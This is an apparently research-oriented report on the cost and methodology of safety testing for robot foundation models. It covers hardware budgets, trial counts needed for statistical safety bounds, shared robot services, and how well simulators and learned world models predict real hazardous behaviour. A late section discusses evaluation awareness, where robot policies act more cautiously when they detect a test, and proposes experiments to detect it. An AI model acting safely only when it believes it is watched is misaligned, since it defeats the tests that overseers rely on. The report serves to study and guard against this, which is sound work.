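The bimanual station that Allshire and colleagues used has two larger arms, called YAMs, and they give its price as $8,000. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar station that cost under $6,000 in total. That total is hard to reproduce at list prices, because the manufacturer, i2RT Robotics, lists one arm at $2,999 on its product page, *YAM Standard*, so two arms alone cost $5,998. The recommended setup in *MolmoAct 2* (2026), the research institute Ai2's announcement of the same model, also includes three depth cameras, a mount and a table. A discount or a later price rise could explain the gap, and i2RT donated some of the arms that Ai2 used for testing. For a buyer today, $8,000 is a more realistic budget, which leaves about $2,000 for cameras, a frame and the "leader" arms that an operator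 moves by hand to steer the robot.

That is still cheap by recent standards. ALOHA, the design that popularized two-armed teleoperation, costs about $20,000 according to Allshire and colleagues and about €21,000 according to Cadene and colleagues. The open-source project *OpenArm* advertises a complete two-armed system for $6,500. The AgiBot G1, a larger two-armed robot, costs about $30,000.

The Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm common in university labs, is harder to price. Cadene and colleagues say only that hobby arms can cost a fraction as much. For planning, it's reasonable to assume about $30,000 with a gripper and cameras, but that isn't a quoted price. For comparison, ROBOTIS sells single research-grade arms for about $11,500 and $14,400.

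Unitree sells its R1 humanoid from $4,900, plus $300 to $1,200 for shipping and any import duties, but owners can write their own software only for the EDU version. RoboStore, a US distributor, lists that version at $15,950. Unitree's larger G1 costs far more with capable hands. An equipment record at MIT lists a $60,000 quote for a G1 EDU, with a purchase date of December 2025.

| Robot | Price | Source and date | Can test | Poorly suited to |
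|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm | About €225, or €550 for two arms | Cadene and colleagues, 2026 | Choices between light objects, misleading signs | Heavy objects, dangerous force |
| Bimanual YAM station | About $8,000 | Allshire and colleagues, 2026 | Cloth, tools and other two-handed tasks | Moving around a home |
| ALOHA | About $20,000 | Allshire and colleagues, 2026 | Two-handed tasks | Long runs without repairs |
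| Franka arm | About $30,000 (assumed) | No quoted price | Precise one-armed tasks, comparison with other labs | Two-handed tasks |
| AgiBot G1 | About $30,000 | Allshire and colleagues, 2026 | Longer household tasks | Walking and falling |
| Unitree R1 EDU | $15,950 | RoboStore, 2026 | Walking, balance, falls | Fine handling |
| Unitree G1 EDU with hands | $60,000 | MIT, December 2025 | Walking and handling objects near people | Long unattended runs |

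A weak arm has an advantage for safety research because it cannot easily hurt anyone. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) required each robot they chose for public use in *RoboChallenge* either to limit its own force or to be too weak to hurt anyone easily. An SO-101 is weak enough that a researcher can let it make bad decisions on a desk, but the same weakness makes it a poor choice for studying excessive force. Its small size also makes some decision tests harder to interpret. An SO-101 could carry a scrap of cloth to a toy stove, but a policy that drops it there may have recognised the stove as a toy. A YAM station can handle a real dishcloth beside a full-sized burner, which can stay cold as long as it looks hot.

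Software support further limits the choice of robot. Ai2 says MolmoAct 2 works without extra training only on the SO-100, the two-armed YAM and the Franka. NVIDIA's GR00T tools for humanoids centre on the G1 and the H2 Plus rather than the cheaper R1, according to RoboStore's *The Unitree R1 Was Named a Best Invention of 2025*. Someone who buys an R1 to study a robot foundation model may have to record demonstrations and adapt a model before starting any safety work.

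### Labour, repairs and computing

The biggest running cost is usually a person's time. Someone has to put the objects back, start the policy, watch the robot and record what happened. Huang and colleagues allow 90 seconds for each attempt, which leaves 30 seconds to reset the scene if the whole trial takes two minutes. Allshire and colleagues allow 120 seconds for throwing bottles into a bin but 390 for folding a T-shirt. Fifty T-shirt trials that all ran to the limit would take nearly five and a half hours, not counting resets.

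The person who resets the scene can also affect the result. Yakefu and colleagues found that the success rate for the same model, task and props could vary from 0% to 100% between runs. They compared three kinds of testers: people who had recorded the training demonstrations, newcomers who had only read the instructions, and developers trying to make their own model look good. The developers got higher scores by finding positions from which the policy tended to succeed. In safety research, the bias could run the other way if testers looking for failures drift toward positions that cause them. To reduce this variation, the team had testers match each scene to a reference image, as Huang and colleagues do. This made results more stable than relying on experienced testers, and it lets a lab hire people who don't know the task well.

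Demonstrations also add labour costs, which depend heavily on the operator's skill. In Allshire and colleagues' T-shirt data, one operator averaged 59 seconds per demonstration, while another took 205 seconds and produced worse folds. At $40 an hour, those demonstrations cost about $0.66 and $2.28 each.

Some labs have automated the resetting. *RADAR* (2026) describes a robot cell built for round-the-clock testing, in which a motorised platform rearranges the scene. Armnet, a public test service, has an SO-101 press a button on an instrumented panel. The button springs back by itself, and the panel scores each attempt. A dishcloth test is harder to automate because the cloth lands in a different heap each time and somebody has to pick it up.

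Robots also break. Yakefu and colleagues report that their ALOHA-style and ARX-5 arms, which were much cheaper than their industrial UR5 and Franka arms, failed significantly more often. When an arm fails during a test, the team cancels the run and resumes it after maintenance. A lab without a spare robot has to wait for the repair. i2RT Robotics now offers repairs in the US, which should shorten the wait for American owners of YAM arms. Humanoids need even more attention. In a continuous test for *Humanoid Everyday* (2025), a humanoid ran for over 100 minutes on one battery, but people had to step in three times because motors had overheated. MIT's G1 arrived with a gantry for hanging it safely but without the straps.

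Cheap arms have limited built-in protection. The YAM has a configurable 400-millisecond motor timeout, according to i2RT Robotics. Such a timeout protects against a crashed program or a loose cable, but it won't stop a policy that keeps sending commands as it carries a cloth to a stove. A person should therefore stay within reach of an emergency stop, and the labour cost doubles if the lab's rules require a second person.

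Computing costs depend on whether the researcher runs, fine-tunes or pretrains a model. A gaming card is enough to run π0, and Cadene and colleagues measured peak memory of only 1.75 GB for SmolVLA, a smaller VLA with 450 million parameters. For fine-tuning on a single task, Allshire and colleagues trained their VLA for 200,000 steps with 192 samples in each, at about 7 trillion operations per sample:

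$$200{,}000 \times 192 \times 7.0\times10^{12} \approx 2.7\times10^{20}\ \text{operations}$$

An H200, the data-centre GPU they used, might sustain about $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, or 40% of its peak. At that speed the run takes roughly 190 GPU-hours, or about $560 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Pretraining the same model used batches 48 times as large for the same number of steps, so it would take about 9,000 GPU-hours and cost about $27,000. Most safety projects can avoid the pretraining cost by starting from a released model.

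### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose a robot performs an unsafe act with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no unsafe act in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Allshire and colleagues ran 50 trials per task. Even if no unsafe act occurs in 50 trials, the robot could therefore still act unsafely in about 6% of attempts. The table shows the cost of stricter bounds, assuming two minutes per trial and $40 an hour for one tester, including overheads.

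| Trials with no unsafe act | 95% upper bound | Hours | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 1.7 | $67 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | $400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $4,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | $40,000 |

One hundred hours of testing is a lot of work but feasible. Allshire and colleagues released more than 100 hours of recorded robot tests, though these covered many models and tasks. With a second person present, 3,000 trials would cost $8,000. If each trial took 390 seconds, as a slow T-shirt fold can, the 3,000 trials would take 325 hours and cost $13,000 with one tester. If the robot commits one unsafe act during testing, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe acts rises to about 4.7/$n$, and the researcher needs about 4,700 trials to get it down to 0.1%.

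Even a 0.1% rate of unsafe acts is a loose standard for a home robot. A robot that did 20 tasks a day at that rate would do something unsafe about seven times a year. Testers would need more than 20,000 trials without an unsafe act to support a claim of less than one a year.

The assumption of independence is often the weakest part of the calculation. Three thousand trials in one kitchen are weak evidence of how a robot will behave in another. If a team ran 50 trials in each of 60 kitchens, and the robot's behaviour depended entirely on the kitchen, the team would have only 60 independent observations and a bound of about 5%. Varying the scene is therefore more informative than repeating it, but it takes longer. The 500-hour dishcloth test, with 15 trials in each of 1,000 kitchen arrangements, would cost $20,000. If the robot behaved well throughout, the bound would be 0.3% even if each arrangement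 counted as a single observation.

Much safety research doesn't need such strict bounds. If a policy puts the cloth on the stove in 5% of attempts, 50 trials have a 92% chance of catching it at least once, for $67 of labour. Measuring an improvement takes more trials. Detecting that safety training has cut unsafe acts from 10% to 5% takes about 430 trials before training and 430 after, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Those trials take 29 hours and cost about $1,150. A small team can therefore find common failures and test remedies on a physical robot, but showing that rare failures are absent is a much larger project.

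### A first-year budget

The following comparison covers one researcher's equipment and running costs for a year, excluding salary. Both robot projects include 20 hours of recording demonstrations and 200 hours of tests, at $40 an hour. All three projects need a $5,000 workstation and 1,000 hours on rented data-centre GPUs at $3 an hour, enough for about five fine-tuning runs of the kind described above. Repairs cost 20% of the robot's price. The YAM station takes up 100 square feet, rented at $40 per square foot a year, while the hobby arm fits on a desk. All these figures except the robot prices are assumptions, and local wages and rents could change them considerably.

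| Cost | Single hobby arm | YAM station | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and cameras | $1,050 | $8,000 | – |
| Workstation | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Repairs | $210 | $1,600 | – |
| Emergency stop, barriers and props | $300 | $1,000 | – |
| Space | – | $4,000 | – |
| Recording and testing labour | $8,800 | $8,800 | – |
| Rented GPUs | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Hosted model use | – | – | $5,000 |
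| **Total** | **$18,360** | **$31,400** | **$13,000** |

The YAM project costs about 2.4 times as much as the language-model project, but adding $100,000 for the researcher's salary and benefits brings the totals to about $131,000 and $113,000, a difference of 16%. For the hobby arm, the difference is 5%. A funder who already pays for language-model safety would hardly notice that difference. Language-model costs vary widely, and a project that runs long tests on the best hosted models could easily spend more than either robot project.

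Time may deter a lone researcher more than money. Someone who already owns a suitable computer and does all the recording and testing alone could start with the hobby kit for under $1,600, including repairs and safety equipment. The 220 hours of robot work would take them five and a half 40-hour weeks, whereas a language-model researcher could leave experiments running overnight.

These conclusions apply to small tabletop robot arms. If the same project used a G1 humanoid at MIT's quoted price, with the other assumptions unchanged, the budget would rise to about $94,000, nearly as much as the researcher's pay. Cost therefore explains the scarcity of safety research on humanoids much better than it explains the scarcity of such research on arms.

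### Sharing robots

Several groups let outsiders run policies on robots they don't own. For a safety researcher, the most important factor is who gets to set up the scene.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) relies on a person beside each robot to compare policies. Its evaluators work at seven universities, all using a Franka arm with the same gripper and similar cameras. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives the addresses of two remote computers, without learning which models they run. The evaluator arranges the objects, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, picks a favourite and explains the choice in writing. The server combines these comparisons into a ranking.

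The RoboArena network accepts outside policies and new evaluators. It had logged 3,883 sessions and 10,783 episodes by 17 July 2026, according to *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a summary by the data vendor Claru. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that people submit many more policies than the evaluators can easily test, and that most tasks involve picking things up and putting them down.

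Someone who submits a policy to RoboArena can't specify that it be tested with a stove. A lab with a matching robot could join as an evaluator and set up that scene itself, since evaluators choose their own tasks and decide what makes one policy better than another. But the ranking would still show only which policy evaluators preferred, not how often a policy did something dangerous. The protocol also assumes that every policy is safe to run in a broad range of scenes, so it would be reckless to submit a model trained to misbehave when the evaluator doesn't know which model is running. A researcher with no robot can still search the published recordings and comments for unsafe behaviour at almost no cost.

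RoboChallenge offers remote users ten robots of four types. Users run their models on their own computers, which request camera images over the internet and send movements back to a queue. This arrangement suits interpretability and monitoring research, because a researcher can record a model's internal activity while it controls a real arm, or put a filter between the model and the robot. The filter has to check each movement before it enters the queue, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The hosts set the 30 tabletop tasks and reset the objects, so the service doesn't suit studies that need custom hazards. Low competence would also complicate a safety study, since a robot that avoids causing harm may simply have failed at its task. The best model in the first round, a fine-tuned π0.5, completed only 43% of its attempts.

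Armnet's public SO-101 is easier to use but narrower. Users submit a publicly available policy and watch it try to press a green button 20 times. Twenty attempts without a failure would put an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate. More runs could lower that bound, but only for button-pressing. Having to publish the policy is awkward for anyone studying a model with a deliberately planted flaw. Humanoid Everyday provides similar remote access to Unitree's G1 and H1 for policies trained on its dataset. Researchers avoid the $60,000 purchase, but the robot is in someone else's lab, and the host would have to agree to any hazardous scene.

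None of these services appears to have a separate route for safety experiments. Paid testing is more flexible in principle. Ai2 hired Cortex AI, a robotics data and evaluation company, to compare five policies on eight two-handed tasks, and a safety team could try to commission a dishcloth test in the same way. The Physical AI Safety Institute's planned fellowship would lend robots directly. Until it does, a researcher who wants to test an unusual scene and can't pay a company to do it will probably need a partner with a robot. Since a single-arm kit costs $1,050, buying one may be simpler.

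## How far simulation can replace a robot in safety tests

Even someone who owns a robot may prefer to run some safety tests in a simulator, which resets itself and can place a simulated toddler next to a knife without endangering anyone. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulated tests on one RTX 4090 ran about seven times faster than tests on the real robot. Whether simulated tests can replace physical ones depends on what is being tested. A simulator may be good enough to show which of two policies works better but still predict poorly whether either would ever put a cloth on a hot stove.

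### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

Much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from contact. Whether a can slips out of a gripper depends on friction, the can's weight distribution and exactly where the fingers land, and nobody measures all of that for every object in a kitchen. Li and colleagues gave most objects a uniform density and a typical friction value for their material, sometimes asking GPT-4 for the density. *R2S-Eval* (2026) warns that if an object starts even slightly out of place in the simulator, the gripper touches it at a different moment, and a movement that worked on the real robot can fail.

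The simulated arm may also move differently from the real one. When Li and colleagues copied the real controller's settings into their simulator, the simulated arm strayed from its recorded path and missed a Coke can. They then replayed recorded movements and searched for the joint stiffness and damping that best reproduced the path. With those settings, the simulated arm picked up the can.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate, because a dishcloth can fold into many shapes and its folds press on one another. Many simulated tests avoid them. Li and colleagues used mostly rigid objects, and *MolmoB0T* (2026), which describes a family of policies trained in simulation, covers only rigid and hinged ones. In a dishcloth test, poor cloth physics affects how the cloth lands more than where the policy decides to carry it.

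A simulator's rendering can affect test results as much as its physics. In one of Li and colleagues' simulated tasks, Octo-Base, an open robot policy, never succeeded with the arm's default colouring but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of their corrected colourings. The same weakness appeared outside the simulator. When the team wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance fell more than that of RT-1-X, a policy that had also been less affected in simulation.

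Real sensors are noisier and slower than simulated ones, unless a programmer adds noise and delay to the simulation. A wrist camera's images blur when the arm moves, and its exposure shifts when someone opens a curtain. On a real robot, the scene keeps changing while images travel to the model and the model computes a response. A simulator can pause the scene during that time, which makes slow policies look better than they are, especially when something other than the robot is moving. For example, a policy that makes two predictions a second could miss a hand that darts toward a burner between predictions.

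People are probably the largest omission from simulated safety tests. A physics engine can calculate how a cup falls but not whether a child will grab for it. Programmers can script some human reactions, but the test then covers only the behaviour they thought of. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, single out people and non-rigid objects as very hard to simulate accurately with ordinary physics software.

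Errors in simulated friction and motor response most distort tests of action safety, such as how hard a gripper squeezes. Poor rendering and the absence of people matter more in tests of decision safety, because the policy has to recognise a burner or anticipate what a child will do.

### Training in a simulator and testing in one

A developer who trains a policy in simulation doesn't need the simulator to be exactly right. Developers usually vary lighting, textures, friction and camera positions so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. Researchers at Ai2 used this approach to train MolmoBot, a VLA, on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and none from a real robot. In 120 pick-and-place trials on a real Franka arm, MolmoBot succeeded 79.2% of the time, according to *MolmoB0T*. The comparison model, π0.5, had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data and succeeded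 39.2% of the time. A version of MolmoBot for a mobile robot opened doors in only two of nine attempts, though hardware faults interfered.

Policies can learn in a simulator and then work on a robot, at least with rigid objects on a table. Grading a policy is different because the simulator has to match one particular real setting. Li and colleagues graded policies in many randomised versions of a scene and in a single version made to look like the real room. The randomised scores tracked real performance less well, with an average correlation of 0.78 against 0.92 for the single version. Randomising scenes helps a policy learn, but it also means testing the policy in scenes unlike the one it will face.

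Some of MolmoBot's simulation results give a misleading picture of its performance on a real arm. Training on 100 kinds of object instead of 10 improved picking in simulation, but performance on the real arm soon levelled off. With only 30 real trials per version, though, a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. Across a wider set of simulated tasks, MolmoBot beat π0.5 by 64.1% to 10.0%, or more than six to one, compared with two to one on the real arm. The tasks weren't identical, but a policy trained on rendered images has an obvious advantage when tested on them.

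*R2S-Eval* deals with this by training two copies of each policy, one on real data and one on simulated data, then checking whether the same policies perform best in both settings. According to the paper, the two copies need not behave alike. This approach is acceptable for a developer choosing between training methods, but much less useful to a safety tester with a finished model, because a dangerous behavior may be specific to that model's weights.

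### The ABC experiment

Allshire and colleagues checked their simulator directly against their two-armed robot, as part of an open project they call ABC. They used 12 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training:

- Four came from their VLA, trained on the public ABC-130K dataset.
- Four came from ABC-DiT, a policy with no large language model inside, trained on the same data.
- Four came from ABC-DiT trained on a mixture of the team's internal data and simulated demonstrations.

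Each checkpoint attempted three tasks: throwing plastic bottles into a bin, loading plates into a dish rack, and turning mugs the right way up. Each task had 50 trials per checkpoint, for a total of 1,800 trials on the real arms. The team recorded whether each attempt fully succeeded and how far it progressed, then averaged the scores across the three tasks. Every checkpoint therefore had a simulated and a real score for both success and progress.

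The simulated and real scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 for success and 0.91 for progress, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Correlations this high would very rarely occur by chance in 12 unrelated pairs of scores (p = 0.0004 for success and 0.00005 for progress).

Twelve points still leave a lot of uncertainty about how strong the relationship is. The standard way to calculate an interval is to convert the correlation $r$ to a quantity $z$ whose error is roughly normal:

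$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad z\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r=0.85$ and $n=12$, the Fisher transformation gives $1.256\pm0.653$, which converts back to a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.96 for the correlation. The simulator could therefore be anything from a weak guide to an excellent one. For progress, the interval is about 0.70 to 0.97.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes 12 independent points. Checkpoints of the same model share an architecture and most of their training, so they tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Nobody has estimated how many independent policies the 12 are equivalent to, but if it were six, the interval for success would run from about 0.12 to 0.98. Checkpoints from different stages of training are also easier to compare correctly in simulation, because almost any reasonable test can separate a half-trained policy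 from a finished one. A developer usually needs to choose between two good policies.

Success rates in the simulator and on the robot can also differ even when the correlation is high. If every policy succeeded half as often in the simulator as on the robot, the correlation would still be 1. Averaging across tasks can hide further differences. In the team's separate comparison of model designs, the best two scored 67% and 74% for full success with the bottles but 1% and 2% with the mugs. If the 12 checkpoints were similar, their average success rates would be a very poor measure of performance with the mugs.

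Results from other simulators suggest caution about applying the ABC figures elsewhere. SIMPLER, the earlier system from Li and colleagues, recreates two common robot setups by pasting simulated objects onto photographs of the real background and matching their textures. On three groups of tasks with a Google robot, it achieved an average correlation of 0.92 across six checkpoints. The team also introduced a score for ranking mistakes, the mean maximum rank violation:

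$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the last term is 1 if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A ranking mistake therefore counts for more when the two policies' real success rates are further apart. SIMPLER scored 0.056, so the worst mistake for a typical policy was to misorder it with one whose real success rate differed by about 6 percentage points.

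SIMPLER's results correlated much less with real results when newer policies were tested. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real Franka arm, using five recent VLAs and nine tabletop tasks. The average correlations were 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports that SIMPLER doesn't support the wrist cameras that most leading VLAs use, which may partly explain its low score. The real results were also noisy, with only five attempts for each combination of policy, task and type of scene change.

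Fine-tuning the VLAs on a few simulated demonstrations raised REALM's average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies' weaknesses in simulation matched their real weaknesses less well than with no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is also risky in safety tests because it changes the model under test and could remove or add the behaviour that the test is supposed to find.

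### Hazardous instructions in simulation and on a robot arm

All these correlations concern whether robots complete ordinary tasks. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested decision safety in both settings, using pairs of scenes that require almost the same movement but differ in whether the robot should make it. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. A robot that fails in both scenes may just be clumsy, but one that completes the safe task and holds back from the hazardous one is more likely to have recognised the danger.

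The benchmark has 51 hazardous scenarios, including fire, chemical and electrical hazards, and the main simulation experiment used ten pairs. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only, then ran about 150 safe and 150 hazardous episodes per pair. They recorded three stages in each episode:

1. In an **attempt**, the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object.
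2. In a **commitment**, the gripper or the object it carries reaches the position just before harm would occur, such as a fork at the mouth of a socket.
3. In a **completion**, the robot finishes the task, which in a hazardous scene means that the harm occurs.

Recording whether a robot commits to a hazardous task, as well as whether it completes it, makes the test less dependent on accurate contact physics. A robot that carries a phone to a hot cooktop and then fumbles it has still made the wrong decision. By the end of fine-tuning, π0 completed 36% of safe tasks. It completed 33% of hazardous ones but reached the commitment stage in 61% of hazardous episodes. All four models became more likely to complete hazardous tasks as they got better at safe ones.

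The team then tested π0 on a real Franka arm with five groups of tasks, each containing two safe instructions and one hazardous one, and ran 100 trials per instruction. They used a soft mannequin as the baby, disconnected the power strip and left the cigarette unlit. The robot completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of hazardous ones. This supported the main conclusion from simulation, that π0 had learned the movements without learning when to refuse them. Adding demonstrations of refusal to its training cut hazardous completions to 4% in simulation and 0.4% on the arm, so the simulator also predicted that this remedy would work.

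The agreement is weaker for individual hazards. Four of the physical tasks have close counterparts among the ten simulated pairs:

| π0 completion rate | Simulation, safe | Simulation, hazardous | Real arm, safe | Real arm, hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 71% | 67% | 89% | 82% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 47% | 44% | 33% | 25% |
| Pouring or mixing cleaners | 29% | 28% | 29% | 17% |
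| Throwing away valuables | 28% | 25% | 42% | 41% |
| **Average** | **44%** | **41%** | **48%** | **41%** |

The average rate of hazardous completion is 41% both in simulation and on the real arm, but the rates differ by 11 to 19 percentage points on each task. With 150 simulated and 100 real attempts at each task, sampling error is unlikely to explain most of these differences. The outlet task has a higher rate than the valuables task in simulation but a lower one on the real arm, so a team using the simulator to decide which of these two hazards to fix first would have chosen the wrong one.

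Some of the disagreement may come from grasping, since the real robot was also worse than the simulated one at the safe version of the outlet task. Differences in training could also explain some of it if the team fine-tuned π0 separately for each setting. The team ran only π0 on hardware, so the experiment can't show whether the simulator would rank different models correctly for safety. Testing that would require running several models on the real arm. Researchers could then calculate a rank-violation score for safety by replacing the success rates in the formula with rates of hazardous completion.

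### Rare unsafe choices

In HazardArena, the robot received an instruction to do something dangerous, and π0, the policy controlling it, carried it out nearly as often as its skill allowed. The hazards were therefore not rare, and the simulation only had to show that nothing stopped the policy from following dangerous instructions. A rare failure would be harder to predict, such as a robot that is told only to put the dishcloth down and puts it on the stove once in a thousand attempts.

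Average success is a poor guide to safety because it treats all failures alike. Suppose two policies each put a cloth on a rail 90% of the time. When they fail, one drops it on the floor and the other puts it on a burner. A simulator could reproduce their success rate perfectly without distinguishing between them. A tester therefore has to score the unsafe act itself and then check that score against a real robot.

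Running more simulated trials solves only part of the problem. The $3/n$ bound from clean trials applies only to the setting in which they took place. To say anything about the real robot after $n$ clean simulated trials, the tester has to add an allowance $\delta$ for how much higher the real rate might be:

$$p_{\text{real}}\lesssim\frac{3}{n}+\delta$$

With 30,000 clean trials, the first term is 0.01%. But if the real rate could be one percentage point higher than the simulated rate, the bound is still about 1%. To show by direct comparison that $\delta$ is below 0.1 points, the tester would need roughly 3,000 clean trials on the physical robot, and those trials would support a bound of 0.1% without the simulator.

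Simulators are much more useful for finding unsafe behaviour than for ruling it out. A researcher could run the dishcloth instruction in 10,000 simulated kitchens, pick the 20 in which the policy reached for the stove, and rebuild a few of them around a real arm. They could then spend an afternoon running a few dozen physical trials to check whether the robot does the same thing. If it does, they have found a real failure. But this method would miss failures that occur only in the real world.

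This kind of search works best if the simulator makes policies fail for realistic reasons. On the real arm in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by changes in layout. The order was the same in REALM, but in VLA-Arena changes in layout had by far the largest effect. Someone searching for dangerous failures in VLA-Arena might therefore spend most of their time varying the layout, when testing unfamiliar objects would have been more revealing.

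### Learned world models as test environments

A world model trained on video and robot data avoids much of the work of building thousands of simulated kitchens. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes how such a model can stand in for the real environment. The policy receives a starting image and chooses a movement, the world model generates the next image, and the policy responds to that. The world model relies on whatever patterns it learned from its training data, so nobody has to specify friction or program how a cloth folds.

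Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a simulated test environment by fine-tuning the company's video generator, Veo 2, on robot data. They compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the generated videos. The fine-tuned model ranked the policies accurately, although its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The project included more than 1,600 real-world trials.

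The team also used the system to search for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes containing hazards and used another Gemini model to discard any where the image alone or the request alone showed what was safe. One remaining scene showed a person's hand near a red block, with the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand. In another video, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the team recreated these scenes with real props, the robot behaved unsafely in the same ways.

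This use of the search-and-confirm approach is encouraging because it succeeded with scenes nobody had to build in a physics engine. But the confirmed cases are only examples, so they don't show how many of the hazards found in generated video would be false alarms, or how many real hazards the search missed.

World models also make mistakes that a physics engine wouldn't. Choromanski and colleagues show an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles something else. They also report trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. Their episodes last only eight seconds, which is long enough to grab a block but too short for most household chores. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing world models tend to generate successful endings after a failed grasp. Its model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but the paper measured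 that error against a physics simulator, so the error relative to a real robot could be larger.

The models tested in *DreamTrue* were too optimistic, while the one based on Veo was too pessimistic, so testers can't apply a standard correction. Both errors matter for safety, because a model can hide a real hazard by showing a successful handover when the robot would actually drop the knife, or create a false one by making a cup appear in the robot's path.

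Some very high correlations come from easier tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success for six policies. Its world model received the first image and the actions each policy had produced in a real session, then predicted the outcome. The policies never responded to generated images, so errors in those images couldn't alter their actions and build up. The method also needs a recording of the policy's actions, so testers can't use it for scenes that exist only in simulation.

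*RoboWorld* (2026) did let policies react. It recreated the RoboArena tests for eight policies and produced a ranking close to the one from the real tests. This took 100 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, which would cost $300 at $3 an hour. However, GPT-4o scored the videos, and a safety version would need a judge that reliably detects a hot burner or a finger in the wrong place.

A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), similarly concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but help to rank policies. For safety tests, *StressDream* (2026) steers the world model toward failures that the tester describes in words, because ordinary generation may miss them. The resulting predictions are deliberately pessimistic. They can show that a planned movement leaves little room for error, but not how often the accident would happen.

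### Whether a model will recognise a simulator

Even a very accurate simulator would mislead testers if Alt and colleagues are right that frontier robot models will soon develop evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when they are being tested. They also worry that a robot given safety training in scenes that look simulated might learn to be careful only in such scenes.

The experiments with SIMPLER, HazardArena and Veo compared simulated and real behaviour to validate the simulators or the safety findings. They weren't designed to detect evaluation awareness and provide no direct evidence of it in robot foundation models, though it remains a plausible hypothesis.

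Evaluation awareness is worrying when a policy avoids hazards more often in the simulator than on the real robot but performs ordinary tasks equally well in both. A policy can react to how a simulator looks without having this kind of awareness. For example, Octo-Base failed when the simulated arm had the wrong colouring, which shows confusion rather than greater caution around hazards.

HazardArena's paired scenes allow a rough check of whether π0 acts more safely when it detects a simulated test. π0 completed hazardous tasks about 92% as often as safe ones in simulation, and about 86% as often on the real arm. If it had acted more safely in simulation, the simulated figure should have been lower than the real one. But this is weak evidence, because the two sets of tasks differed and π0 had no training in refusal, so it had little ability to act more safely during a test. The physical scenes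 may also have looked like tests, because they used a mannequin and a disconnected power strip.

A better experiment would start with a policy that has learned to refuse some hazardous instructions. Researchers could show it the same pairs of scenes at several levels of realism, from plain graphics to a real room, and see whether hazardous commitments became more common relative to safe ones as realism increased. Allshire and colleagues provide software that can render their simulated scenes simply or in much higher quality. With access to the policy's weights, researchers could also look for an internal signal that distinguishes simulated images from real ones, suppress it, and check whether the policy became less careful. Most of this work can be done in a simulator, although the comparison with a real room requires a robot.

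The risk probably depends on how the robot was trained. It seems greatest for robots controlled by a general-purpose language model, because such a model may have learned a lot about how people test AI. MolmoBot's robot training, by contrast, used only rendered scenes, so a simulated kitchen is closer to what that policy was trained on than a real one is.

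## What private robot datasets hold and what shared ones offer

MolmoBot is unusual because its robot training took place entirely in simulation. Most robot foundation models need recordings of physical work, which somebody has to make, whereas developers of language models could start from text that people had already written. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text and notes that robotics has no comparable public stock. Recording by teleoperation occupies a robot and a person for as long as the recording lasts. The operator often can't feel what the gripper is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

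### What anyone can download

The older open datasets mostly show one-armed robots doing short tasks. Allshire and colleagues report that BridgeData V2 has about 100 hours of recordings from an inexpensive WidowX arm in 24 environments, and that DROID has 350 hours from Franka arms in more than 500 scenes. Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from many labs and robots, but Allshire and colleagues consider it hard to use because the quality varies widely and the instructions and movement data are poorly documented.

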